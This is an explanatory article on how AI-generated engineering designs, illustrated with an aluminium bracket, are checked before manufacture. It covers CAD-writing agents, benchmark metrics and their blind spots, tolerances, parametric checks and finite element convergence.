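# Checking AI-generated engineering designs before they are manufactured

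## How does AI design a physical part, and what has to be checked?

Computer-aided design (CAD) uses software to describe the shape of an object precisely enough for someone to make it. For most of its history, engineers built that description by hand, one feature at a time, such as by drawing a rectangle, giving it a thickness and adding a hole. Software can now do much of this work. A generated design is a part or assembly whose geometry comes mainly from an optimiser, a learned model or an AI agent. Before a generated design is manufactured, someone has to check whether it meets its specification, meaning the written, checkable requirements, and whether it serves the design intent, which is what the part is for and how it must behave, including anything nobody wrote down.

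A simple aluminium plate bracket is enough to show the whole process. It is 100 mm long, 60 mm wide and 8 mm thick, with a 5.5 mm hole near each corner. Each hole takes an M5 bolt, which is 5 mm across, leaving 0.5 mm of clearance for fitting.

### Topology optimisation

Topology optimisation dates from the late 1980s and needs no training data. The engineer marks out the volume that material may occupy, protects the regions that must stay (for the bracket, a ring around each bolt hole) and states one or more load cases. A load case is a combination of forces, supports and conditions. One for the bracket might have two holes bolted to a wall and a 500 N downward force on the other two. The algorithm then calculates where in the volume to put material.

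To do that it has to predict how each candidate bends, and for this it uses finite element analysis (FEA). FEA divides a part into many small elements and solves the equations of mechanics over all of them together, which gives stress, deflection, vibration or buckling. In its standard form the optimisation problem is:

minimise c = uᵀKu, subject to Ku = f, Σ ρₑvₑ ≤ V and ε ≤ ρₑ ≤ 1

Here u is the list of displacements at the points where elements meet, f is the list of forces at those points, and K is the stiffness matrix, which relates the two. The superscript T turns the column u into a row, so the product is a single number. Each element e has a volume vₑ and a density ρₑ, which ranges from ε, a positive number close to zero, to 1 for solid metal. V is the total volume of material the engineer allows. Because Ku = f, uᵀKu equals force times displacement, summed over the part. Engineers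 call this sum compliance, and a part with low compliance is stiff. Without the limit V, the solution would be to fill the whole block with metal.

The algorithm starts with every element at the same density and runs the FEA. It then calculates how much adding a little material to each element would change the compliance, moves material towards the elements where it reduces compliance most, and repeats until the layout stops changing. Most versions also give half-dense elements disproportionately little stiffness, commonly by making stiffness proportional to ρₑ³, so that elements tend to end up solid or empty. With V at 40% of the block, the bracket would become something like a set of struts between the bolt holes.

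The formula includes only stiffness and volume unless the engineer adds further constraints for peak stress, fatigue and room for a spanner. A forgotten load case is worse, because the algorithm removes material wherever it isn't needed to carry the stated loads. If nobody listed a sideways knock, the finished bracket may have very little material to resist one.

### Learned shape generators

Developers build a learned generator by training a model on a large collection of existing designs, then sample new designs from it. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), an article on AI agents in engineering analysis, lists generative adversarial networks, variational autoencoders and diffusion models as examples. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted examples, so it can turn pure noise, step by step, into something that resembles its training data.

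Developers differ over what the model should produce. *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-CAD models, cites SkexGen and BrepGen, which take different approaches. SkexGen outputs construction steps, a flat sketch followed by an extrusion that gives it depth, and predicts each step from the ones before it. BrepGen uses diffusion to produce the faces and edges of the finished solid directly.

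A model trained on enough brackets would produce a plausible bracket. But this kind of training optimises for resemblance to the examples and doesn't account for forces unless the developers include them, so a part can look normal even if a web of metal in it is too thin for its job. This makes the design a weaker starting point than one from topology optimisation, which uses the stated loads to shape the part.

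### Agents that write CAD code

Language models come at the problem through programming. CadQuery is a Python library in which a short program defines a solid, and *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) puts its popularity down to the skill that language models already have with Python. The bracket takes a few lines:

```python
import cadquery as cq

bracket = (cq.Workplane("XY").box(100, 60, 8)
           .faces(">Z").workplane()
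           .rect(80, 40, forConstruction=True).vertices()
           .hole(5.5))
cq.exporters.export(bracket, "bracket.step")
```

The program makes the block, finds its top face, lays an 80 × 40 mm guide rectangle on it and drills a hole at each corner of that rectangle.

An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, so it can inspect what it made. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a CadQuery program, and a separate, fixed program runs it and exports the solid. The agent can then ask for 21 rendered views, including close-ups and x-ray cuts, and revise the code. When it submits the design, FEA software checks it against the requirements and returns a list of failures and margins for the next attempt, with up to ten attempts in all. *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and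 Barati Farimani, 2026) splits the correction into two nested loops, an inner one for code that fails to run and an outer one for incorrect geometry. The outer loop is useful because a program can run without errors and still put the holes 8 mm from the edge instead of 10 mm.

Neither loop corrects a bad request. *Clarify Before You Draw* points out that most such systems treat the user's prompt as a fixed specification. If someone asks for "a 100 by 60 plate with four M5 holes", a system that doesn't ask for the thickness and hole positions has to guess them. The agents also remain unreliable on harder work. In Son and colleagues' main test, none of the 400 first attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 met every requirement. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that professional verification was still necessary with the newer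 GPT-6 Astra.

### From program to part

Other software has to be able to read the design, whatever produced it. CadQuery passes its instructions to the geometry engine Open CASCADE, which computes a boundary representation (B-rep), a description of the solid by its exact faces and edges. The bracket's B-rep has ten faces, six flat and four cylindrical, and records which faces meet along which edges. STEP (ISO 10303) is the standard file format for exchanging such solids between CAD systems.

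The raw output of topology optimisation is a field of element densities, so an engineer or a conversion program has to fit smooth surfaces to it. The resulting part differs slightly from the one the optimiser analysed.

A STEP file usually stores a part's shape but not the reasons for it. Fabbaloo's *Text-To-CAD Is Getting More Real, But It's Not There Yet* (2026) says that a real CAD model holds intent as well as shape, such as which dimensions are important and which features relate to which. In the CadQuery program above, the four holes depend on one rectangle, so changing its size moves them all, but the exported file stores them only as four cylinders, without that link.

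To mill the bracket, manufacturing software plans toolpaths, the lines the cutter will follow, and translates them into code for a particular machine. For instance, "G1 X80 F600" typically moves the tool in a straight line to X = 80 at 600 mm a minute. For printing, software converts the exact surfaces into a mesh of flat triangles, often in the STL format. A program called a slicer then cuts the mesh into layers and writes the machine code that deposits or fuses each one. Some AI tools produce meshes from the start. AdamCAD, which the CAD journalist Ralph Grabowski tried for *AI is my CAD Co-Pilot* in 2026, writes a script for the modelling program OpenSCAD and exports STL for printing.

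These conversions lose information. If 24 flat facets approximate the wall of a 5.5 mm hole, the distance between opposite facets is about 5.45 mm. An STL file also records no units, so importing it with the wrong unit can turn 100 millimetres into 100 inches.

### The questions to ask, in order

1. Is it a valid solid? The bracket's ten faces have to close around a volume, with no gaps and no surface passing through another. A model can look fine on screen and fail this.
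2. Are the dimensions right? Resemblance is no guide here. Son and colleagues note that a design can overlap a reference shape almost perfectly and still have a bolt pattern that is a millimetre out. With half a millimetre of play, the bracket's bolts would not go in.
3. Will it carry the loads? An engineer runs FEA for every load case, and often follows it with a physical test.
4. Can a workshop make it? A cutter has to reach every surface it cuts, and a printer has to support every overhang. The plain bracket is easy. An optimised version with a closed cavity inside would be impossible to mill from one block.
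5. Does the made part match the design? Somebody measures it, and for critical parts looks inside the metal too.
6. May anyone use it? On a workshop shelf that is the owner's decision. On an aircraft or in a hospital pump, a regulator has a say.

The order matters because each answer depends on the earlier ones. FEA results are meaningless if the solid does not close, and a strength calculation for an 8 mm plate does not establish the strength of a 6 mm one. A failure late in the list also means checking earlier questions again. If the bracket bends too far and an agent thickens it to 10 mm, the bolts may now be too short. Zou and colleagues saw GPT-6 Astra repeatedly correct one fault and introduce another in this way.

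### Verification, validation and certification

Two of the terms engineers use for this checking, "verification" and "validation", have more than one meaning. Medical device regulators apply them to the product, while simulation specialists apply them to the computer model.

| | Of a product | Of a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Showing that it meets its specification | Showing that the software solves the equations correctly |
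| Validation | Showing that it meets its users' needs | Showing that the equations describe reality well enough for the use |

Suppose a laboratory bolts the bracket to a rig, applies the specified 500 N and measures how far it bends. A simulation specialist will call this test validation if it is used to check the FEA prediction against the measurement, while a device regulator will call it verification because it checks the part against a written requirement. For the regulator, validation means showing that the bracket works for the people who rely on it, in their actual equipment and conditions. Two reviewers can therefore both sign off "validation" on the same project after looking at different evidence.

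Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that a product or part meets the applicable rules. It depends on the other evidence and does not replace it.

### Why the work moves from drawing to checking

The verification burden is all the analyses, tests, inspections, records and reviewer hours needed to justify making and using a design. A generator cuts the drawing time but leaves most of this burden unchanged. Suppose a part takes 8 hours to draw and 12 to check. If a generator cuts the drawing to half an hour, that step is sixteen times faster, but the whole job only shrinks from 20 hours to 12.5, and checking makes up 96% of it.

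Using AI can also make checking harder. A person who draws a part does some checking along the way. For example, a designer may place holes 10 mm from the edge to keep the metal from tearing, and a reviewer can ask about that choice. A generated part may have no such reason on record, so the reviewer has to work one out or test for the problem. Generators also make it easy to produce many candidates. Software can reject those with bad geometry in seconds, but every design that goes forward to manufacture still needs a full check.

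In Grabowski's trial, AdamCAD modelled a lock washer in about 40 seconds. Of the four language models it offered, only Gemini 3.1 Pro got the washer right. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 were faster but wrong. A user had to know what a lock washer looks like to benefit from any of the models.

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center uses generated designs on real missions. NASA says a CAD specialist starts from the mission's requirements and draws the surfaces where the part connects to the spacecraft or instrument, plus any bolts and fittings. Commercial software then produces the structure. Ryan McClelland, the engineer who developed the process, described the time saving as "days instead of months" in the notice for a June 2026 seminar, *Text-to-Spaceship*. Holmes's article *Text-to-spaceship*, in the magazine DEVELOP3D, describes a newer version in which the engineer talks or types to a language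 model, which writes an input file. A topology optimisation engine turns that file into a CAD model, a finite element model and a stress report. McClelland told Holmes of more than 60 applications, and of getting from requirements to machined metal in under 48 hours.

Those figures come from the developer, and the time covers only the work up to the machined part, before anyone tests it. The automatic stress report also calls for some caution because it comes from the same pipeline as the design. If it uses the same list of load cases, any case missing from the list will be missing from both. McClelland acknowledges the need for hardware: "You've got to build things. You've got to test."

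In a student contest at MIT in spring 2026, seven teams had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine with AI help. According to MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, Zolti Spakovszky, one of the professors in charge, found that manufacturing remained the slowest step. One team that had used AI heavily reached a full engine test, but the rotor rubbed against its housing and seized. The winners had mostly resisted using AI. Seven teams are too few to prove much, but the result fits the arithmetic above.

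Companies are also trying AI on the checking itself. GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components in Sweden, let Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use a language-model agent to prepare loads for a structural analysis. The agent read the company's written procedure and the engine maker's data, then ran the company's existing, verified tools without changing the part's geometry. The data differed from the previous delivery in four ways. Two of the changes, a switch to imperial units and a new correction factor of 1.04 on some forces, would have caused a conventional script to produce wrong numbers without any error message. The agent handled all four changes in ten runs out of ten. This is a good result, but the sample is small. By the article's formula, ten straight passes support a success rate of at least 74% with 95% confidence, and showing 99% would take 299 straight passes.

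An engineer still has to review the agent's plan and sign off its output, which is part of the work of checking. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues found this hard to do well. After a second AI agent had approved the first one's work, they caught themselves reading the conclusion before examining the steps that led to it.

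## How is a generated shape checked against its specification?

Much of a specification is geometry, which software can check without calculating any forces. The easiest check is whether the program that defines the shape runs and produces a closed solid. Progressively harder checks are whether the sizes and positions are right, whether separate parts fit together, and whether the model stays correct when someone changes a dimension.

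### A program that runs and a solid that closes

A generated CadQuery program can fail because it has a syntax error, calls a function that doesn't exist or never finishes a calculation. It can also run and produce nothing useful. In *BenchCAD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of CAD programs. They ran each program in an isolated process, stopped any that ran longer than 30 seconds and threw out any solid with practically no volume.

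The next test is whether the faces enclose a volume. In a proper solid, two faces meet at every edge (or one face wraps round and meets itself, as the wall of a hole does). An edge with only one face borders a gap, so the shape has no definite inside and isn't watertight. An edge where three or more faces meet is non-manifold. Two blocks that touch only along one edge have this fault, because four faces meet at a joint with no thickness, which nobody could make. A solid can also intersect itself, for example when a pipe bends so tightly that its wall passes through itself.

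Counting is an extra check that takes little computation. *CAD-from-Code* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of separate pieces, tunnels and enclosed voids in a generated part with the numbers in the correct one. The bracket should have one piece, four tunnels and no voids. If a hole stops short of the far side, the tunnel count drops to three.

How often do current models pass? Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, tested language models on 106 designs, such as chairs, tables and card holders, most of them with several components. Each model got a written description and a list of the components and joints, and had one attempt to write a CadQuery program. The output then went through five checks:

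1. Code: the program runs and exports a STEP file.
2. Geometry: the solids are watertight, manifold and free of self-intersections, and no two components overlap.
3. Structure: the right components are present.
4. Interface: the components connect in the right places, with the right kind of joint and the right clearance.
5. Function: a vision-language model, meaning an AI model that takes images as well as text, looks at drawings of the design and judges whether it would work.

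| Model | Program ran | Valid geometry | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 105 of 106 | 95 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 70 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 | 62 | 25 |

GPT-6 Astra now rarely writes programs that crash, but it still failed on 45 of the 106 designs. Its main geometric fault was self-intersection. Of its outputs, 103 were watertight, but only 95 were free of self-intersections.

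### Dimensions and tolerances

A B-rep stores the wall of a hole as an exact cylinder, so a program can read its position directly. This one checks the bracket from the first section:

```python
import cadquery as cq

part = cq.importers.importStep("bracket.step")
assert part.solids().size() == 1
assert part.solids().val().isValid()

for wall in part.faces("%CYLINDER").vals():
    c = wall.Center()
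    print(round(c.x, 3), round(c.y, 3))
```

It should print four positions, 40 mm either side of the centre in one direction and 20 mm in the other. (The function `isValid` catches most faults in the solid, but some self-intersections need a separate, slower test.)

*Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, by Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026), turns the requirements in a prompt into small tests of this kind. According to Li and colleagues, a language model writes the tests, and the researchers then try them on a correct part and on deliberately faulty versions. This is sensible, because a test that also passes the faulty versions can't detect their faults.

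No workshop can make a hole exactly 5.5 mm across. A drawing therefore gives each dimension a tolerance, the range of sizes that the designer will accept, such as 5.5 to 5.6 mm. Engineers use a system of symbols called geometric dimensioning and tolerancing (GD&T) to specify how far a feature may deviate from its ideal shape or position, measured from named reference surfaces called datums. For example, a position tolerance of 0.2 mm on a hole means that the hole's axis must lie inside an imaginary cylinder 0.2 mm across, centred on the specified position.

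The right tolerance for a feature depends on what the feature does. An M5 bolt in a 5.5 mm hole has 0.25 mm of room on every side. If the threaded holes in the wall were perfectly placed, each hole in the bracket could be up to 0.25 mm off, which is a position tolerance of 0.5 mm. The holes in the wall vary too, so the designer has to divide the 0.5 mm between the two parts.

A plain STEP export like the bracket's contains only the ideal dimensions. Someone still has to specify the tolerances, and inspectors later measure the manufactured part against them.

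### Why a high overlap score can hide a misplaced hole

Many benchmarks skip individual dimensions and compare the whole shape with a reference. The commonest measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two shapes share divided by the volume that at least one of them fills:

IoU = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B)

Identical shapes score 1, and shapes that don't touch score 0.

Suppose a generator moves one of the bracket's holes 1 mm outwards along the plate. The correct bracket has a volume of about 47,240 mm³. The error removes a sliver of about 44 mm³ on one side of the hole and leaves an extra 44 mm³ on the other, so the IoU is (47,240 − 44) / (47,240 + 44), or about 0.998.

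That bracket doesn't fit, because only three of its four bolts go in. The threaded holes in the wall are 80 mm apart, but the matching holes in the plate are now 81 mm apart. Each bolt has 0.25 mm of room, so two bolts can absorb an error of at most 0.5 mm in the distance between their holes. Sliding or turning the plate doesn't help, because neither changes the distance between its holes.

Chamfer distance, the other common measure, compares surfaces. A program samples random points on both shapes, finds the nearest sampled point on the other shape for each one, and averages the squared distances. Barkley and colleagues use 10,000 points per shape. On the bracket, the moved hole's wall makes up less than 1% of the surface, so the error adds about 0.005 mm² to the average. Two random samples of the same correct bracket would differ by about 0.5 mm², which is enough to hide the misplaced hole.

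This matters most for BenchCAD, because its scores have risen so fast. The benchmark contains 17,900 CadQuery programs for parts from 106 families, including gears, springs and flanges. In its main task, a model receives a picture showing a part from four directions and writes a program to reproduce the part. The group that maintains BenchCAD says it scores the results by intersection over union (IoU) and uses no AI judge.

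In results from spring 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported an average intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 95.9% for that model and 83.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% on a slightly modified version of the benchmark. *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (Stevenson, 2026) reports a rise from 20% to 96% in eight months and notes that the task only involves reproducing a part from images.

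This is real progress in reading shapes from pictures, but it is weak evidence of whether bolts will fit. The scoring program rescales each part to fit a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 small cubes (voxels). For the bracket, each voxel would be about 1.6 mm wide, more than the hole has moved. The rescaling also removes absolute size, so a bracket 100 inches long would score the same as one 100 mm long. If the 95.9% is an average IoU, the bracket that doesn't fit would score above that average.

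Zhang and colleagues know about the problem. Their own list of typical errors includes a hole drilled 2 mm off centre in a part with an IoU of at least 0.95. For a second task, in which the model edits an existing program, they use a stricter score:

score = (IoU after the edit − IoU before) / (1 − IoU before)

Here both IoUs compare the part with the intended result. A model that changes nothing scores 0, however similar the two shapes were at the start. But the task includes only edits where the starting IoU is below 0.99, so it would exclude a change as small as moving one of the bracket's holes by 1 mm.

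A better solution is to check the regions that matter to the part's function. Li and colleagues keep parts at their true size and define small regions that must contain metal and others that must stay empty. For the bracket, the empty regions could be four cylinders, each 5 mm across, where the bolts go. Moving one hole by 1 mm fills about 17% of its cylinder with metal, while the IoU of the whole part falls by only 0.2%. They score each functional group by its worst region, so one misplaced hole lowers the score even if the other three are correct.

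BenchCAD's maintainers planned version 2.0 around agents that use tools and revise their work. The references in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) list its publication date as 12 October 2026.

### Parts that have to fit together

Two solid parts can't occupy the same space, so software computes the volume that each pair of parts shares, which should normally be zero. The main exception is a press fit, where the designer deliberately makes a pin slightly larger than its hole. The specification has to include this overlap.

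A loose joint also passes the zero-overlap test, so MUSE measures clearance too, which is the width of the opening minus the width of the part that goes into it. A 20 mm tongue in a 20.2 mm slot has a clearance of 0.2 mm, which the program can compare with an allowed range. GPT-5.5 was second best at choosing the right kind of joint, but its clearances were wrong by 0.48 mm on average, the largest error of any model measured. GPT-6 Astra's were wrong by 0.33 mm on average. The bracket's bolts have only 0.5 mm of clearance in total. Dong and colleagues could measure clearance only where a joint existed and matched the reference, so these averages leave out the worst failures.

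A model that rebuilds single parts well may do poorly on assemblies. In tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon had the best score for rebuilding single parts from drawings, 0.891 out of 1, but scored only 0.295 for assemblies. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best score for assemblies, 0.688. Each model attempted each task once.

Small gaps can also get past several checks. In the CADSmith tests by Barkley and colleagues, a quadcopter frame with an IoU of 0.985 passed the geometry software's checks and an AI judge's review of three rendered views, despite small gaps between the arms and the central hub. If the gaps went all the way through, counting the separate pieces would have revealed them.

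### Changing a dimension

Engineers usually need a part in more than one size. A customer may want a longer version, or a test may show that a wall has to be thicker. The CAD program should then update everything that depends on the change.

The bracket program from the first section places the holes on an 80 × 40 mm rectangle, whatever the plate's size. If someone lengthens the plate from 100 to 120 mm, the holes keep their spacing and end up 20 mm from the ends instead of 10. That is right if the bracket has to fit existing holes in a wall, but wrong if the bolts were meant to stay near the ends. A program that always put the holes 10 mm from the ends would produce the same shape at 100 mm, so inspecting that shape alone can't show which rule the program follows. The checker has to know which rule was intended, change the length and measure again.

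Two different benchmarks published in 2026 test this, and both have the name CADEngBench. They share two authors.

The larger benchmark, *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), has 300 parts, each with one task to generate the part and another to edit an existing version, plus 150 other pairs of parts for testing joints. To test a generated program, software rebuilds the part with one parameter set to several values, including the limits of its allowed range. At every value, the solid must be valid, the right feature must change by the right amount, and protected features must stay the same. In one failure, a parameter that should have set only a flange's radius also moved the circle of bolt holes and the base of a cone. The part rebuilt without errors at every size, but at the smallest size its simulated stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa for the correct part.

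Singh and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with one attempt per task. Of 2,400 generated programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and only 432 of those also met the stated requirements and some simple manufacturing rules. The best model passed the parameter test on 41% of parts. Pass rates were higher for editing existing CAD, ranging from 59% to 72%. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the rates are probably out of date. But the gap between producing a valid solid and producing a correct one has persisted, as the MUSE results show.

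*CADEngBench* (Singh and Dubey), the smaller benchmark, has 40 tasks and adds a mathematical check to the parameter tests. The check uses Z3, a solver that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Engineers can use such a solver to search for values that violate a specification.

Suppose a company sells the bracket in several versions, with hole diameters d from 4.5 to 11 mm and each hole's centre always 10 mm from the edge. The specification requires at least 5 mm of metal between hole and edge, so 10 − d/2 ≥ 5. The engineer gives Z3 the allowed range and the opposite of the rule:

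4.5 ≤ d ≤ 11 and 10 − d/2 < 5

Z3 will find a solution, such as d = 11, which leaves only 4.5 mm of metal. If the company caps the range at 10 mm, Z3 will report that no solution exists. This proves that the rule holds for every diameter in the range, while rebuilding the part at 5.5 and 8 mm would show only that those two sizes follow it.

The proof covers the equations, not the solid. If the CAD program ignores d and always drills a 5.5 mm hole, the equations still hold but the part is wrong. It is therefore useful to run both tests, as Singh and Dubey do.

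Their results show that a program running successfully is weak evidence that the shape meets its specification. CADCoder, a model specialised in writing CAD code, produced a valid solid in 39 of the 40 tasks, but passed the parameter and constraint stage in 2 and every stage in 1. The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed every stage in 22 tasks. The level of detail in the prompt also made a large difference, as 20 of 60 attempts passed every stage with the most detailed prompts and 1 of 60 with vague ones.

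### GPT-6 Astra on parts from engineering practice

In October 2026, Zou and colleagues at Zhejiang University published a broader study of GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored 95.9% on BenchCAD. They tested it on 55 cases from engineering practice, using its highest reasoning setting and a server where it could run code, inspect its results and revise them. The researchers checked the outputs themselves rather than relying on the model's own assessment.

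| Task | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build a model from text | 12 | All 12 met the listed requirements, and 11 were valid solids |
| Build a model from engineering drawings | 8 | All the parts were valid solids in 6 cases. Of 3 cases with several parts, 1 could be assembled |
| Build a model from rendered images | 6 | All 6 contained valid solids, with errors in size and local detail |
| Turn a STEP file into an editable model | 11 | 6 were valid solids, and 52 of 60 edits to those 6 worked |

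The other two tasks tested understanding. The model named the right class of part in all 12 cases, but fully identified the machined features, such as holes and slots, in only 3 of 6.

The text results look close to perfect, and twelve passes out of twelve support a true success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence. But they apply only to the listed requirements. Some designs had gaps where parts should have joined, or drive components with nothing to hold them in place, so the mechanism couldn't transmit motion. Nobody had listed "the parts must be connected" as a requirement, presumably because a human designer wouldn't need to be told. Any method that checks a design only against its written specification can miss design intent that nobody wrote down.

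In the drawing cases, two assemblies failed when dimensions had to match across parts. One had overlapping parts, and the other had missing features and wrong dimensions.

The 87% success rate for edits (52 of 60) covers only the six models that were valid solids. The researchers made ten edits to each of these and couldn't test the other five models. Only 4 of the 11 models were valid and also passed all ten edits, which is a better guide for someone who needs an editable file. In one failure, making a housing deeper filled in its holes, because the new material covered them and the holes didn't update.

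The image results also show that high overlap does not rule out a large surface error. Zou and colleagues compared silhouettes, and their best case had an average IoU of 0.99, but the two surfaces were 64 mm apart at the point of greatest mismatch. The images included no dimensions, so some of this gap may be an error of scale rather than shape.

The text cases took 42 minutes on average for simple parts and over an hour and a half for complex ones, and the slowest image case took 3 hours 41 minutes. Each task had only six to twelve cases, so a different selection could change the rates a lot. Still, the same model scored 96% on BenchCAD but produced a fully working editable file in 4 of 11 cases, mainly because the two tests measure different things.

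### Can an AI judge say whether a part is manufacturable?

Some requirements are hard to measure. One option is to show pictures of the part to a vision-language model and ask it for a verdict, as MUSE does in its fifth check. The model scores whether the design has the structures it needs for its use, and whether it looks stable and mechanically plausible.

To test the judge, Dong and colleagues had four people rate outputs for 20 of the designs, then calculated the correlation between the human and AI scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, the correlation was 0.84 for whole designs and 0.72 for individual questions. With GPT-5.5, it was 0.77 and 0.65.

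A correlation of 0.84 is good enough to compare models across many designs, but not to approve a part. With only twenty designs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.94. A judge could also score every design too high by the same amount and still have a high correlation. The ratings covered function and robustness, not manufacturability, so they are at best indirect evidence about whether a workshop could make the part.

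An AI judge and human raters can also agree because they miss the same faults. In *Text2CAD-Bench*, an AI judge ranked seven models in much the same order as three engineering students did, but both scored the same eight rendered views, so neither could see a fault that the views hid. The five annotators in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* had a better chance of finding such faults because they opened the STEP files in CAD software. Accuracy figures on that set can mislead because the annotators accepted 98 of the 125 generated CAD models, so a judge that approved everything would be right 78% of the time.

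Measured rules are a safer start for checking manufacturability. The larger CADEngBench requires walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm across, and no hole deeper than eight times its diameter. The bracket passes easily, since its holes are 5.5 mm across and 8 mm deep. Singh and colleagues describe these rules as general screens, not manufacturing certification. The rules don't cover whether a cutter can reach a surface, how the machinist will clamp the part, or what it will cost.

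Researchers could test an AI judge directly by asking machinists which generated parts they could make, having them make some, and comparing the outcome with the judge's answers. MUSE can't provide that test yet because nobody has manufactured or assembled even its reference designs.

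## When does a simulation show that a part is strong enough?

A part can have exactly the right shape and still break. To predict whether it will, an engineer usually runs FEA and compares the stresses with what the material can take. For the bracket, the work goes like this:

1. Geometry. The engineer imports the STEP file and often removes small details, such as engraved text, that don't affect strength.
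2. Material. The software needs the stiffness of the aluminium. The engineer also needs its yield strength, the stress above which the metal stays bent. Suppose this is 276 MPa.
3. Supports. Two of the holes are bolted down, so the engineer tells the software that their walls can't move.
4. Loads. A 500 N force pushes on the other two holes, 80 mm away, at right angles to the plate.
5. Mesh. The engineer chooses how small the elements should be.
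6. Solution. The software solves Ku = f for the displacements, then works out the stress from how much each element has stretched. It usually combines the stresses in different directions into one number, the von Mises stress, which engineers can compare with the yield strength.
7. Comparison. With a safety factor of 1.5, the limit is 276 / 1.5 = 184 MPa.

A hand calculation is a useful check on the simulation. The force produces a bending moment of 500 N × 80 mm = 40,000 N mm at the bolts. For a plate of width b and thickness t, the bending stress is 6M/(bt²), or 6 × 40,000 / (60 × 8²) = 62.5 MPa here. The stress at the edge of a hole will be higher, but if the FEA gives 6 or 600 MPa across the whole plate, there is a mistake in either the FEA or the hand calculation.

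The answer can be wrong for four reasons:

| Source of error | Example for the bracket | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | The solver calculates the stiffness of an element incorrectly | Run problems with known answers |
| Mesh too coarse | The elements are too big to capture a sharp peak in stress | Refine the mesh and compare |
| Wrong physics or inputs | The model holds the bolts perfectly still, but real bolts give a little | Compare with a physical test |
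| Missing load case | Nobody considered that someone might stand on the bracket | Find out how people will use the part |

### How fine must the mesh be?

Stress can only vary in a simple way within one element, so large elements flatten a sharp peak. Suppose the bracket has a rectangular notch in one edge for a cable, and the stress is highest at the notch's rounded inside corners. The engineer runs the simulation on three meshes, halving the element size each time, and gets peak stresses of 180, 190 and 194 MPa. The limit is 184 MPa, so the bracket passes on the coarsest mesh and fails on the other two.

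The changes, 10 MPa and then 4 MPa, are shrinking by a factor of 2.5. If the error is proportional to the element size raised to some power p, halving the size divides the error by 2ᵖ. This gives the observed order of convergence:

p = ln(10/4) / ln 2 ≈ 1.3

If the pattern continues, further refinements will add 1.6 MPa, then 0.64 MPa and so on. These add up to 4 / (2.5 − 1) ≈ 2.7 MPa, so the extrapolated peak stress is about 197 MPa.

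Engineers often report the remaining error as a grid convergence index (GCI), which includes a customary margin of 1.25 for a study with three meshes:

GCI = 1.25 × (4/194) / (2.5 − 1) ≈ 1.7%

The grid convergence index (GCI) gives an uncertainty of about 3.3 MPa for the result on the finest mesh. It covers only error from the mesh, so a model with the wrong load can still have a very low GCI.

Refining a mesh takes a lot of computation because halving the element size in all three directions multiplies the number of elements by about eight. After two halvings, the third mesh has roughly 64 times as many elements as the first. Engineers usually refine only the regions where they expect high stress, which works if they have identified those regions correctly.

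Sometimes the computed peak stress keeps rising as the mesh is refined. If the notch has perfectly sharp right-angled corners, the theoretical stress there is infinite, which is called a stress singularity. Each halving of the element size then multiplies the computed peak by about 1.37, so a peak of 180 MPa would rise to about 247 and 338 MPa on the next two meshes. A singularity can also occur under a force applied at a single point, or at the edge of a rigidly fixed region.

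No real part has infinite stress, because real corners are slightly rounded and metal yields. The engineer can model the corner's actual radius, or use the stress in the section as a whole instead of the peak. But ignoring every singularity would be unwise, since cracks often start at sharp corners in real parts too.

### A bracket analysed from a photograph

A rule such as "reject the part if the peak stress exceeds the limit" is easy to automate, but it can give a badly wrong result at a singularity. Wilke (2026) describes an example in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*. He gave a team of nine AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, one photograph of a steel L-shaped bracket held against a wall. The agents estimated its dimensions, guessed that it was for a domestic shelf carrying 200 N, ran the established FEA program CalculiX and wrote a report. The work took 22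 minutes and cost about a dollar.

The agents didn't know how firmly the wall would hold the bracket, so they tried three assumptions. They took the yield strength as 200 MPa and the safety factor as 1.5, which gives a stress limit of 133 MPa. The 30 N column below is rescaled, which is valid because stress in this model is proportional to load.

| Stress compared with the 133 MPa limit | At 200 N | At 30 N |
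|---|---|---|
| Peak, with all three screw holes held rigidly | 1651 MPa, fail | 248 MPa, fail |
| Peak, with the whole back face held rigidly | 799 MPa, fail | 120 MPa, pass |
| Peak, with the lower two holes free to slide vertically | 2024 MPa, fail | 304 MPa, fail |
| Bending stress at the bend, calculated by hand | 480 MPa, fail | 72 MPa, pass |

At 200 N, an automatic rule would have rejected the bracket whichever peak stress it used. That would have been correct, because even the hand-calculated stress is far over the limit. But the margin would have been wrong, since the peaks imply that the bracket has between 10% and 25% of the strength needed to avoid yielding, while the hand calculation gives 42%. At 30 N, whether the rule rejected the bracket would depend on the support assumption.

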